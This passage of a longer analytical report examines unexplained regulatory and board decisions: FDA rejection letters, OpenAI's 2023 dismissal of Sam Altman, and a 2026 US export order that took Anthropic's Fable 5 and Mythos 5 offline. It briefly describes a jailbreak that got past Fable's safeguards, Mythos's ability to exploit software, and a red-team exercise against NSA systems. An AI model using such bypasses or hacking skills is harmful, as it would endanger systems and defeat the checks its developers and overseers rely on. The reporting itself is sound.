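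Keeping the reasons confidential can also hurt the regulator. In July 2025 the FDA rejected RP1, a melanoma drug made by Replimune. Twenty-two experts involved in the trial answered the agency's objections and defended the trial's design. BioSpace's *FDA Drops Another Cache of Heavily Redacted Rejection Letters* reports that some analysts alleged possible political interference by Vinay Prasad, who ran the FDA center that reviews such products. The FDA published the rejection letter that September. Such a letter can establish the official objections, but it would probably read much the same whether or not someone had pressured the reviewers.

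The pattern can arise wherever a regulator acts publicly but keeps its reasons confidential. The US order that took two of Anthropic's AI models offline in June 2026 raised the same question of who would explain it.

### Publication, a pause and another apparent pause

On July 10, 2025, the FDA put more than 200 letters online and called the release "radical transparency". All concerned products it had since approved, and Wicks and Butler pointed out in *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy?* (2025) that the vast majority were already on the agency's website. The FDA made a larger change on September 4, when it released 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to publish new ones promptly. According to Wicks and Butler, the public had never had access to such letters. The FDA blacks out trade secrets, confidential commercial information and personal details, but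 leaves the company's name.

Some companies objected at once. Capricor Therapeutics, whose cell therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy the FDA had rejected, complained that the agency had published its rejection letter without warning and accused it of misinterpreting the company's data. Hogan Lovells, a law firm, noted that the FDA had apparently not consulted companies about what to black out.

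On April 20, 2026, the law firm Covington & Burling petitioned the FDA on behalf of an unnamed drug company. The company wanted notice before the agency published a rejection letter and, according to BioSpace, 10 days to contest it. According to *CRL Release Update* (Dickos and Butler, 2026), the petition also argued that the FDA should stop publishing the letters because the releases broke federal law and the agency's own regulations. Of the 127 letters about unapproved applications, at least 36 had revealed a previously undisclosed application. The petition also alleged that four letters contained highly sensitive details of clinical deficiencies.

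The FDA then stopped posting new letters without announcing it. Outsiders could only notice that letters were missing, such as the one for a gout drug the agency had turned down in late June, until a spokesperson confirmed the pause to Fierce Biotech in July. Days later, on July 10, the FDA posted 14 more letters, and then told Fierce Biotech that it would keep publishing "appropriately redacted" ones. The FDA's *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026), published on October 2, restated the commitment to openness. By November 12, however, Liu (2026) was reporting in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* that publication seemed to have stopped again.

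The FDA had begun publishing its reasons for rejecting drugs but left people to guess at its policy on publishing them. A missing letter is therefore harder to interpret than when the agency published none. It might mean that redaction is slow, that the company has objected or that the policy has changed, and investors are likely to pick one of these explanations.

The policy's future is also uncertain. Marty Makary, the commissioner who introduced it, left in May 2026, and *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner* (Gardner, 2026) reported another temporary head on December 1. The FDA wants to strengthen the legal basis for publication with a rule that would end the presumption that an application's existence is confidential. The Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS) reported that the agency planned to propose the rule in October 2026.

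### Signs that companies now say more

Analysts who spoke to BioSpace think companies have become more forthcoming, because the FDA's letter would quickly contradict a misleading account. When the agency rejected a rare disease drug from Disc Medicine in February 2026, the company published the letter alongside its announcement. Joe Thome, another TD Cowen analyst, said biotechnology companies had not typically done this.

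Baral told BioSpace that she was giving a personal impression and had not seen a formal quantitative analysis of the policy. Outsiders could now test that impression by using the published letters to repeat Lurie's comparison on rejections since September 2025. The pause in 2026 would also provide a rough comparison, since companies rejected after April could not be sure that the FDA would publish their letters.

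Publication still leaves some room for selective accounts. Thome points out that redactions leave some statements open to different readings. The minutes of meetings between companies and the FDA also remain private, and a letter may not reflect years of discussion, particularly if the agency changed its policy along the way. Redactions may also create suspicion, as they did in the Flight 800 experiments.

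Much of the praise comes from investors, who have an obvious interest in earlier and better information. BioSpace's *Wall Street the Main Beneficiary of FDA's Real-Time CRL Disclosures* reports doubts about whether serving investors is the FDA's job. Patients benefit most directly when the drug is already on sale, because doctors can still prescribe it for a new use that the FDA has refused to approve. Barbara Mintzes, a pharmacy professor at the University of Sydney who wrote an editorial on Lurie's study, told Reuters Health (in a story republished by The Rheumatologist) that access to the letters would be particularly helpful in such cases.

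### Trade secrets and candor

The case for confidentiality is strongest for manufacturing methods and formulas, which a rival could copy, and nobody in the dispute proposes to publish those. The disagreement is about whether to publish the FDA's criticisms of a clinical trial, such as criticisms of its choice of patients or of what it measured. A company may have spent months and a lot of money learning that a trial design will not satisfy the FDA, and once the letter is public, competitors learn this without spending that time or money. The petition argues that this discourages innovation.

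But the FDA presents the same effect as a benefit, because other companies can avoid repeating the mistake. It also spares volunteers from joining trials that cannot answer the question. Whether the benefit outweighs the harm depends on how much companies would cut back on research if they had to share such lessons, and neither side has measured that. Europe's experience is somewhat reassuring, since the regulator there publishes its reasons for refusals and many of the same companies still apply.

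Eva Temkin, a lawyer at Arnold & Porter, argued at an industry conference in June 2026 that publishing letters for unapproved drugs breaks the FDA's own regulations. RAPS's *Expert* reports a related concern that publication hinders the agency's discussions with companies. Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant, supports publication, but his prediction lends this concern some support. He expects companies to write their applications differently and the FDA to write its letters differently once both know the public will read them. If reviewers start writing for journalists and shareholders, companies could get vaguer advice. Keeping the meeting minutes private limits this risk, because the two sides can still speak frankly before the agency decides.

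Dickos and Butler observe that a letter is also one-sided, because it sets out what is wrong with an application. If it is published, a small company could lose its funding over problems it might have fixed. That is a good reason to let the company reply, and perhaps to publish its reply with the letter, but it does not justify leaving the public with only the company's version.

Confidentiality would be easier to defend if it applied to companies as well as the FDA. Before 2025, a company could describe its rejection as it liked, and the FDA could not respond. One remedy would be to let the agency publish its reasons only after a company had commented on the rejection. This would correct misleading statements, but it would do little for patients who never hear about a drug's risks, because some companies would say nothing, as happened with 11 of the 61 rejections in Lurie's study.

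More modest changes would address most of the petition's complaints. RAPS's *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters* summarizes a 2026 paper that recommends giving companies short notice before publication and justifying redactions line by line. The FDA already notifies companies when someone requests their documents under the Freedom of Information Act. But notice would add work, and according to Gottlieb, the work of redaction originally stopped the agency from publishing the letters.

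## The OpenAI board's unexplained dismissal of Sam Altman, November 2023

When the FDA kept its reasons for rejecting a drug confidential, the drug's maker could supply its own version. Something similar happened in November 2023, when OpenAI's directors dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and would not say what he had done. Altman's colleagues, investors, reporters and anonymous sources offered explanations. The best known was that a secret advance in AI had frightened the board.

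OpenAI's unusual structure gave people some reason to take Altman's sudden dismissal for a safety decision. As Fortune (2023) explained, a nonprofit board oversaw the profit-making company and could fire its chief executive if, for instance, it thought he was commercializing dangerous AI too quickly. The board's mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches human abilities, benefits humanity.

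### Five days in November

On November 17, Altman joined a video call with four directors, and one of them, OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, told him he was fired. According to *Artificial* (2024), a Wall Street Journal podcast series, they gave him little explanation and told him a statement would follow. OpenAI (2023) published the statement that day. In it, the board wrote that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no example.

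The other three directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University. The board appointed Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive and removed OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as chairman. Brockman quit that evening.

*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* describes a meeting over the weekend at which Murati and other OpenAI executives gave the board 30 minutes to explain the dismissal or resign, and said they would quit otherwise. They also argued that losing Altman would destroy the company, which would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. Her reading was defensible, since the mission put humanity ahead of the company, but it did not reassure the people who worked there.

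On Sunday night the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had learned of the dismissal only just before the public did. On Monday it announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join them unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. The signers, who included Murati and Sutskever, complained that the directors had never provided written evidence, despite many requests for specific facts. Late on Tuesday, November 21, OpenAI announced a deal for Altman's return. D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors who had dismissed him to keep his seat.

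### The letter about Q*

The earliest theory, which reporters attributed to insiders within hours of the announcement, was that Altman had been moving too fast for directors who worried about safety. But on Saturday Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff that the decision had nothing to do with malfeasance or with the company's finances, safety or security. On Monday Shear wrote that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety.

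Despite the denials, a more dramatic version appeared on Wednesday, after Altman had won his job back. Reuters reported that several researchers had written to the board about a discovery they thought could threaten humanity, connected with a project called Q* (pronounced "Q-star"). The system could reportedly solve grade-school math problems, which some at OpenAI saw as a step toward AGI. Reuters cited two unnamed people and had not seen the letter. The researchers said to have written it did not reply to Reuters.

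Reuters softened its story over time. An early version called the letter and the algorithm a catalyst for the dismissal and reported that Murati had told staff the letter "precipitated" it. The later version, *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023), called them "key developments" before the dismissal and reported only that Murati had acknowledged the project and a letter. The stronger wording survives in the title of a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Sam Altman's ouster at OpenAI was precipitated by letter to board about AI breakthrough*.

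The Verge's *A recent OpenAI breakthrough on the path to AGI* (2023) reported a rebuttal the same day. An OpenAI spokesperson said Murati had told employees what the news reports were about without commenting on their accuracy. An unnamed person said the board had never received such a letter and that research progress had played no part in Altman's dismissal. Readers had to choose between anonymous sources, and the directors, who could have settled the matter, said nothing about it.

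Others kept the story going. Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and later started a rival company, asked publicly what had scared Sutskever. A week after the report, Altman told an interviewer that he had no particular comment on "that unfortunate leak" and declined to say why the board had fired him. One website republished the interview under the headline *Sam Altman seems to admit the existence of "new secret AI project"*, adding that the project could threaten humanity, though Altman had acknowledged only a leak.

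Q* did exist. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) reported that it had become a project called Strawberry, and Toner has linked the work to o1 and o3, reasoning models that OpenAI later released. In a spring 2025 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner*, Toner said the directors had known about the research, had received no letter about a breakthrough and had not dismissed Altman because of one. She called the Reuters story "totally false". Unlike the SARS rumors in Guangzhou, this rumor was apparently wrong in its main claim, that the project had caused the dismissal.

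### Money, ideology and a rival company

Some people took "not consistently candid" as a hint of financial wrongdoing. Lightcap denied this in his memo, and the later review by outside lawyers also found that OpenAI's finances and its statements to investors had not prompted the decision. But the suspicion had some basis, since Toner later said that Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, while presenting himself as a director with no financial interest in the company.

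Another story cast the dismissal as a coup by opponents of progress, led by Toner. In the fall of 2023 she had co-written a paper that seemed to favor OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. By her account, the board was influenced by Altman lying to other directors afterward to get her off the board, when they were already discussing whether to fire him, and the paper's substance was irrelevant. Sutskever's testimony fits the coup story badly, because he thought the paper was close to "obviously inappropriate" and had at one point supported removing her.

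One piece of evidence later supported the coup story. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, sworn testimony from October 1, 2025, Sutskever said the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership, and he recalled that Toner was the most supportive. But he said the proposal came on the weekend after the dismissal, he did not know which side had made the first approach, and the talks ended very quickly. A company that has just lost its chief executive might well look to another company for leaders, so the talks are weak evidence that the directors had planned this beforehand.

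### The reasons that came out

In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. The lawyers attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between the old board and Altman, not to concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development, and judged that the board's statement had accurately described its reasons. They found that the board had the power to dismiss him but that his conduct "did not mandate removal", and that the directors had acted hastily, without a full inquiry or a chance for him to respond.

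Toner gave examples in May 2024 on The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024). She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had repeatedly given directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes. She also said that in October 2023 two executives told the board they could not trust him, spoke of "psychological abuse" and sent screenshots. By her account, the directors concluded that they could not believe Altman, their main source of information.

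Sutskever's deposition showed that the board had detailed allegations against Altman. At the independent directors' request, Sutskever had written them a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year.

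The deposition also showed that Sutskever's memo relied on claims from Murati that he had believed without checking them with the other people involved. He wrote, for example, that the startup investor Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behavior. He had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from Lightcap, so the directors received a third-hand rumor. Toner later repeated in public that Y Combinator had fired Altman. Its co-founder Paul Graham denied this, saying he had only asked Altman to choose between two jobs. Sutskever told the lawyers he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

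The people involved testified in spring 2026 in Musk's lawsuit, which accused OpenAI of abandoning its founding mission. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports Murati's complaint that Altman would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another. *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) quotes Toner's testimony describing "a pattern of behavior" with no single cause. Altman denied being dishonest. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reports that he spoke of "misunderstandings" and said he had not been trying to deceive the board.

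Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the jury found Musk had sued too late, so the trial did not settle who was right. OpenAI has not published WilmerHale's full report. Shivon Zilis, a former director who is close to Musk, testified that the lack of a public account of what happened worried her more than anything else about the affair.

The role of safety in the dismissal is also still disputed. Reuters' *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024) reports that the new board rejected its predecessors' suggestion that safety concerns had made the dismissal necessary. The two positions are closer than they sound, because directors who think they are getting false information about safety procedures have a safety concern as well as a loss of trust. Nobody now claims that a dangerous product or discovery prompted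 the decision, in the way that safety failings later prompted OpenAI to hold back a model.

### Why the directors said so little

Before the dismissal, the directors kept quiet because they feared Altman's response. Sutskever did not send him the memo because he thought that if Altman learned of the board's discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear". He sent it to the directors as a disappearing email because he worried it might leak. Toner said they expected Altman to do everything in his power to undermine the board if he found out, so they told almost nobody except their lawyers. These are good reasons for secrecy until Friday's video call, but they do not explain why the board stayed silent after Altman knew.

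Protecting sources explains more of the board's silence. Murati had provided much of the evidence, and the board had just put her in charge of the company. Quoting her screenshots would have identified her to Altman, who by Saturday looked likely to return. Toner says other employees had seen him retaliate against critics and were afraid of him.

Legal concerns probably contributed to the board's silence too, although the public evidence for this is thinner. Directors who accuse a famous executive of lying risk a defamation suit, particularly if some of their evidence is secondhand. Robison (2023), in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*, reported Toner's claim that an OpenAI lawyer had tried to intimidate her by warning that she might be breaching her fiduciary duties, the legal obligations that directors owe to the organization they oversee. The warning was more pressure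 to reverse the decision than a reason to keep quiet about it. Afterward, she was still bound by confidentiality as a former director, the review was under way, and she knew that lawyers might later compare her statements for small discrepancies.

Confidentiality also made it harder for Toner to respond to the rumor about Q*. She says she did not deny it because she did not want to reveal OpenAI's work on reasoning before the company did. Denying one rumor can confirm another, but a director could have said that no letter or research result had influenced the decision without confirming that Q* existed. The anonymous person who spoke to The Verge said almost exactly that. Toner came close when she left the board, writing that the directors had not wanted to slow down OpenAI's work.

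### Could they have explained more?

Although the directors could not responsibly have published the 52 pages, they could have published a few facts they knew firsthand: that nobody had told them about ChatGPT's launch, that Altman had not disclosed his ownership of the fund, and that they had received inaccurate accounts of safety procedures. None of this would have exposed Murati or helped a competitor, and Toner said all of it in public six months later. They could also have announced that they had deliberated for several weeks and would hand their evidence to an outside law firm, as the new board did in December.

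A short list of incidents might have looked weak. Toner says Altman could always offer an innocent explanation for any single incident, and an undisclosed product launch does not sound like grounds for removing the head of the world's most prominent AI company. Altman's critics were describing an accumulation of incidents, which is hard to convey in a paragraph. Still, a list that people could dispute would have been better than an accusation without examples.

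With the company close to collapse, employees could reasonably expect directors with strong evidence to produce it. Suppose an employee initially thought the evidence was equally likely to be strong or weak, and believed that directors with strong evidence would show it four times out of five. After days of silence, that employee should have put the chance of strong evidence at one in six. Many insiders concluded from the silence that the board had almost nothing, while outsiders imagined a terrible secret.

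An explanation might not have saved the decision. Toner says staff also backed Altman because some were about to make a lot of money from a planned share sale, many wanted to keep their jobs and teams, and people around them said the company would be destroyed unless he returned. Her detailed account in 2024 did not lead to his removal, although by then he had been back in charge for six months.

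Murati and Sutskever were the board's most natural allies, and both had reasons to distrust Altman. Sutskever testified that he signed the letter to keep the company from being destroyed. Murati also thought it was in danger of falling apart, and she said the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted" and had not been transparent, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*. The board seems to have lost their support indirectly, through its silence. When hundreds of employees who had heard no reasons prepared to leave, Murati and Sutskever, who knew the reasons best, had to choose between supporting the dismissal and keeping the company together.

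An employee who had seen Altman mislead a colleague also could not tell from the board's statement whether the directors meant the same sort of thing, and speaking up alone was risky. Toner said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that when people are afraid to criticize someone powerful, such criticism disappears across the board. If the board had published three examples, such employees would at least have known that they were not alone.

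Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly either way about the dismissal. He later called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. But the directors had discussed the dismissal for several weeks, long enough to draft a one-page explanation and ask their lawyers which sentences the board could defend.

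## The US order that took two Anthropic models offline, June 2026

On Friday, June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter restricting its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Criminal penalties backed the restrictions, and that night the company switched off both models for every customer in the world. Officials published neither the letter nor their reasons. They gave the public about as little explanation as OpenAI's directors, who had given their reasons for dismissing Altman in one vague sentence.

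The two models share one underlying system. In April, Anthropic said an earlier version of Mythos was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that it was too dangerous for general release. Anthropic let only selected organizations use that version, through a program called Project Glasswing, to repair their own systems. It released Fable 5 to the public on June 9 with added safeguards meant to keep customers from using the hacking skills.

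### A routine form with an unusual reach

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes it as a way for the Commerce Department to notify one company confidentially that it now needs a license to export something. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the department regularly sends such letters to chip companies about particular customers in China and does not make them public.

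Although the secrecy was therefore routine, the order's scope was unusual. Lutnick required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national, anywhere, access to either model. US export rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), points out that the department had long held that remote use of cloud software is not an export.

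Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that, according to a source at Anthropic, officials called the company at 1 p.m., cited a "national security threat" without details, and allowed 90 minutes to take the models down. An official told Axios that the government had already spent hours that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone, and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

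Reuters saw a copy of the letter on Monday, and Bloomberg published the text on Tuesday. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), which carries the Reuters story, reports that Lutnick feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's, reports that he gave no basis for the restrictions. Both descriptions are fair, because Lutnick named a legal category of danger but offered no facts to show that it applied. The leak therefore revealed his order without explaining the reason for it.

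### The bypass that Amazon reported

Anthropic gave the first detailed explanation of the order, much as drug companies used to give their own accounts of why their drugs were rejected. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), posted that evening, attributed the order to a reported "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. The company said that the technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that other public models could find the same flaws.

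Unlike the FDA, the government responded, though informally. On Saturday David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote on X that a partner trusted by both sides had found the bypass and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model.

Reporters identified the partner as Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on June 11, during a call about something else, and that they urged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also contacted officials, according to Axios. Trump broadly confirmed this account the following week, telling Axios (2026) that "a competitor and a part owner" had turned Anthropic in.

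There was a bypass, and Amazon's report of it set off the order, but it is much less certain how dangerous the bypass was. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had only asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. When Anthropic later tested other models, every one it tried, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the single piece of attack code that Fable had produced. But Anthropic ran those tests and chose Moussouris, and officials have published no assessment of their own.

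### Retaliation, or a Korean phone company

Some people doubted that the bypass was the real reason. In February, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models because the company would not let the military use them for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then labeled the company a "supply chain risk", a label no US business had received before, and Anthropic went to court. Within hours of the June order, Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that some saw it as further punishment. Dean Ball, a policy expert who had briefly worked for the Trump administration, said he could not tell whether the order was "lawfare" against Anthropic or extreme hawkishness about national security.

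The argument that the order was retaliation rests on motive and selectivity. Sacks and other officials had publicly attacked Anthropic, and the government restricted only Anthropic's models, although the company insisted that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do everything shown in Amazon's report. But no document or witness has shown that the Pentagon dispute influenced the decision, and Sacks denied that it had. Amazon, which made the complaint, had also invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. Two weeks later, officials asked OpenAI to limit a model too, just after Altman had sat beside Trump at the G7 summit. This counts against spite as the only motive, though Anthropic had received an order rather than a request.

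The remaining explanation, which concerned China, comes closest to the legal grounds that Lutnick cited. On June 13, *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) quoted one unnamed person who said the White House suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Albergotti could not establish which group it was or how officials knew. Anthropic said that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their talks about the bypass.

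The Washington Post soon published a fuller account, which Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* summarizes. Anthropic had shown officials a list of 111 organizations it planned to admit to Glasswing, then disclosed that about 50 others already had access. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials believed had ties to China. WIRED identified it as SK Telecom, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*, and SK denied any such ties. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking and electronic spying agency, had pushed for emergency controls before Fable came out. Gizmodo points out that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the Post, and a story in which officials were already prepared to act makes Amazon's role look smaller.

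Anthropic's denial does not contradict the Post, because it covered only the talks about the bypass. A source close to the company confirmed an earlier government request to cut off a telecommunications company. The two explanations are also compatible, since officials who already doubted Anthropic's control over Mythos would have interpreted Amazon's report in the worst way. This combined account is probably the best available, but a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable and approved its release. If this person and the Post are both right, then, oddly, one part of the government cleared the model while another was trying to stop it.

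### "Mythos hacked the NSA"

About a week after the order, social media users began claiming that Anthropic's model Mythos had hacked the NSA. They based the claim on a June 14 Economist article that quoted Senator Mark Warner as saying that the head of the NSA had told him Mythos broke into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. Few people had noticed the quotation before then. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached almost all NSA classified systems* reports that The Economist's writer called the claim false on June 21. The break-in was an authorized test, and the testers had combined Mythos with other tools.

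As in Allport and Postman's experiments, a qualifying detail disappeared in the retelling and the frightening part survived. People then used the story to explain the order, because the government had not made its reasons public. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Implicated in NSA System Breach* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an international database of AI incidents, correctly describes a "red team exercise" (a simulated attack) but presents it as the cause of the export ban, a reason no official had given. The guess is plausible, because such a test could well have alarmed the NSA, but the database records it as fact.

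### How the order ended

On June 26 Lutnick let a list of approved organizations, along with Anthropic's own foreign employees, use Mythos 5 again. In a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work on "protocols and standards" but did not say what these were. He lifted the remaining controls on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable returned the next day. The conditions, listed in Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026), were that Anthropic look for and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity to the government. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls.

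Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases but flagged more harmless programming requests. The company promised officials early access to future models and computing capacity for their tests. Anthropic also reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing unit, had examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

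CAISI's reported opinion is hard to reconcile with what Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler testified that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to. Officials at the State, Defense and Energy departments review license applications, but they do not have to approve "is informed" letters. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns, although Trump had discussed Amazon's complaint in an interview a month earlier. "It wasn't based on a phone call," Kessler said. He attributed the order to the government's own evaluation of the risks, and when lawmakers asked who did such evaluations, he named CAISI.

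If Anthropic described its opinion accurately, CAISI, the unit Kessler named, thought highly of the safeguards that Lutnick had found inadequate. CAISI may have been more worried on June 12 than two weeks later, or other evaluators may have persuaded Lutnick. An interagency review might have revealed such disagreements, at least inside the government. The public still does not know what foreign spies could have done with Fable that they could not do with other models, or whether anyone in China had used Mythos.

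### The case for acting fast and in secret

Defenders of the order can argue that the government had little time. Fable was already on sale, and a delay of days could have mattered if the bypass gave anyone who learned it access to Mythos's full abilities. A public rule takes far longer to issue than a letter. Publishing the technique would have taught it to attackers, and explaining a suspicion about China might have revealed how US intelligence had formed it. Officials also told Politico that the order was a last resort after hours of asking Anthropic to cooperate (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*).

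Anthropic's own warnings helped the government's case. The company had said publicly that Mythos was too dangerous to release, and the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus said a government will eventually believe a company that describes its product as a munition. Mayer Brown's lawyers thought the models' reported abilities gave some factual basis to the finding of a military intelligence risk, but they found no precedent for applying it to every foreigner worldwide.

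The argument that secrecy protected the technique held for only a few hours, because Anthropic published a general description of it the same night. The government's evaluation, standard and procedure remained secret. Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) contains twelve questions that two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick on June 18. Only three were requests for evidence about the danger. It is hard to see how a hacker could have used the answers to the others, which concerned matters such as the legal authority for the order, when officials had first warned Anthropic, what would persuade them to lift the order and who would decide.

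Critics focused on how hard this made it for outsiders to judge the motive. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* said it was hard to tell whether the order was a safety decision or an attempt to crush a company the administration disliked. The secrecy was not evidence either way, because the department keeps such letters private whatever its motive. With a published standard, security researchers could have checked whether GPT-5.5 or any other model also met it but had not been restricted. Just Security similarly proposed that the department end the speculation by issuing guidance on the threat, how to fix it and whether other models might face the same restrictions.

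Not all critics thought the order was wrong. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research group, acknowledges that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It objects that this administration had a record of punishing opponents, so people had little reason to trust reasons they could not see. Someone who trusts the administration will find that unpersuasive, and nothing officials released would settle the disagreement.

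### Limits that nobody announced

On June 26, the day Lutnick partly relaxed the order, OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 models to only a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) notes that the limits had already leaked. OpenAI said it was acting at the government's request. Altman called this "bad news" on X and wrote that the process was not quite what the company considered optimal. In early July the administration agreed to a broad launch. OpenAI's customers, like Anthropic's, learned that the government was behind the delay, but OpenAI's announcement did not identify a particular danger.

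An executive order of June 2 had called for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government their models up to 30 days before release. On August 4, officials briefed selected companies on the finished framework and said the government would not publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The order classified the tests of hacking ability. That secrecy is easy to defend, because a developer or a spy could use the questions to prepare. But the order did not require secrecy for the rest of the framework.

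Parts of the framework leaked the same day. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks but does not clearly define either term, and that it excludes models that anyone can download. A company that had not been briefed could not tell whether its next model would be covered. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports worries that such companies would stay out of the program because they knew too little about it. Two months later, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Meanwhile, officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on the models it tested, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Gizmodo's *White House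 Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes.

The government may also have stopped models that the public never heard about. On December 6, VandeHei (2026) reported in the Axios article *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He likened this to "a secret regulatory regime" and wrote that it was not entirely clear why officials kept it quiet. He did not name his sources, and he gave no names or dates for the affected models, so outsiders cannot check the claim. But it fits what officials had partly acknowledged. In August, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* that the agency had a key role in the testing program, but that its deputy director did not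 say which companies were taking part.

VandeHei approved of the government's conduct, which he discussed mainly in connection with the NSA's warning about encryption that month. There is a reasonable argument for keeping rejections quiet, because announcing that a model is too dangerous to release lets foreign spies know which company to steal from.

But people have heard that the government blocked some models and don't know which, so any late release could be one of them. A developer that delays a launch because of an ordinary bug can say so, but the framework was expected to include nondisclosure rules, and a developer bound by them might have to give the same explanation after a government refusal.

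## Models that developers held back in 2026

A developer that holds back its own model can usually explain why, because no official has forbidden it to speak. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI made three decisions of this kind between them and gave part of their reasons each time. In April Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it was too good at hacking. In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after poor results on tests of alignment, meaning how closely a model's behavior matches what people want. In November Anthropic postponed training its next model. None of these decisions seems to have produced a rumor as persistent as the one about Q*. Most of the doubts on record are about the developers' sincerity rather than what they might be hiding.

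### A warning that leaked

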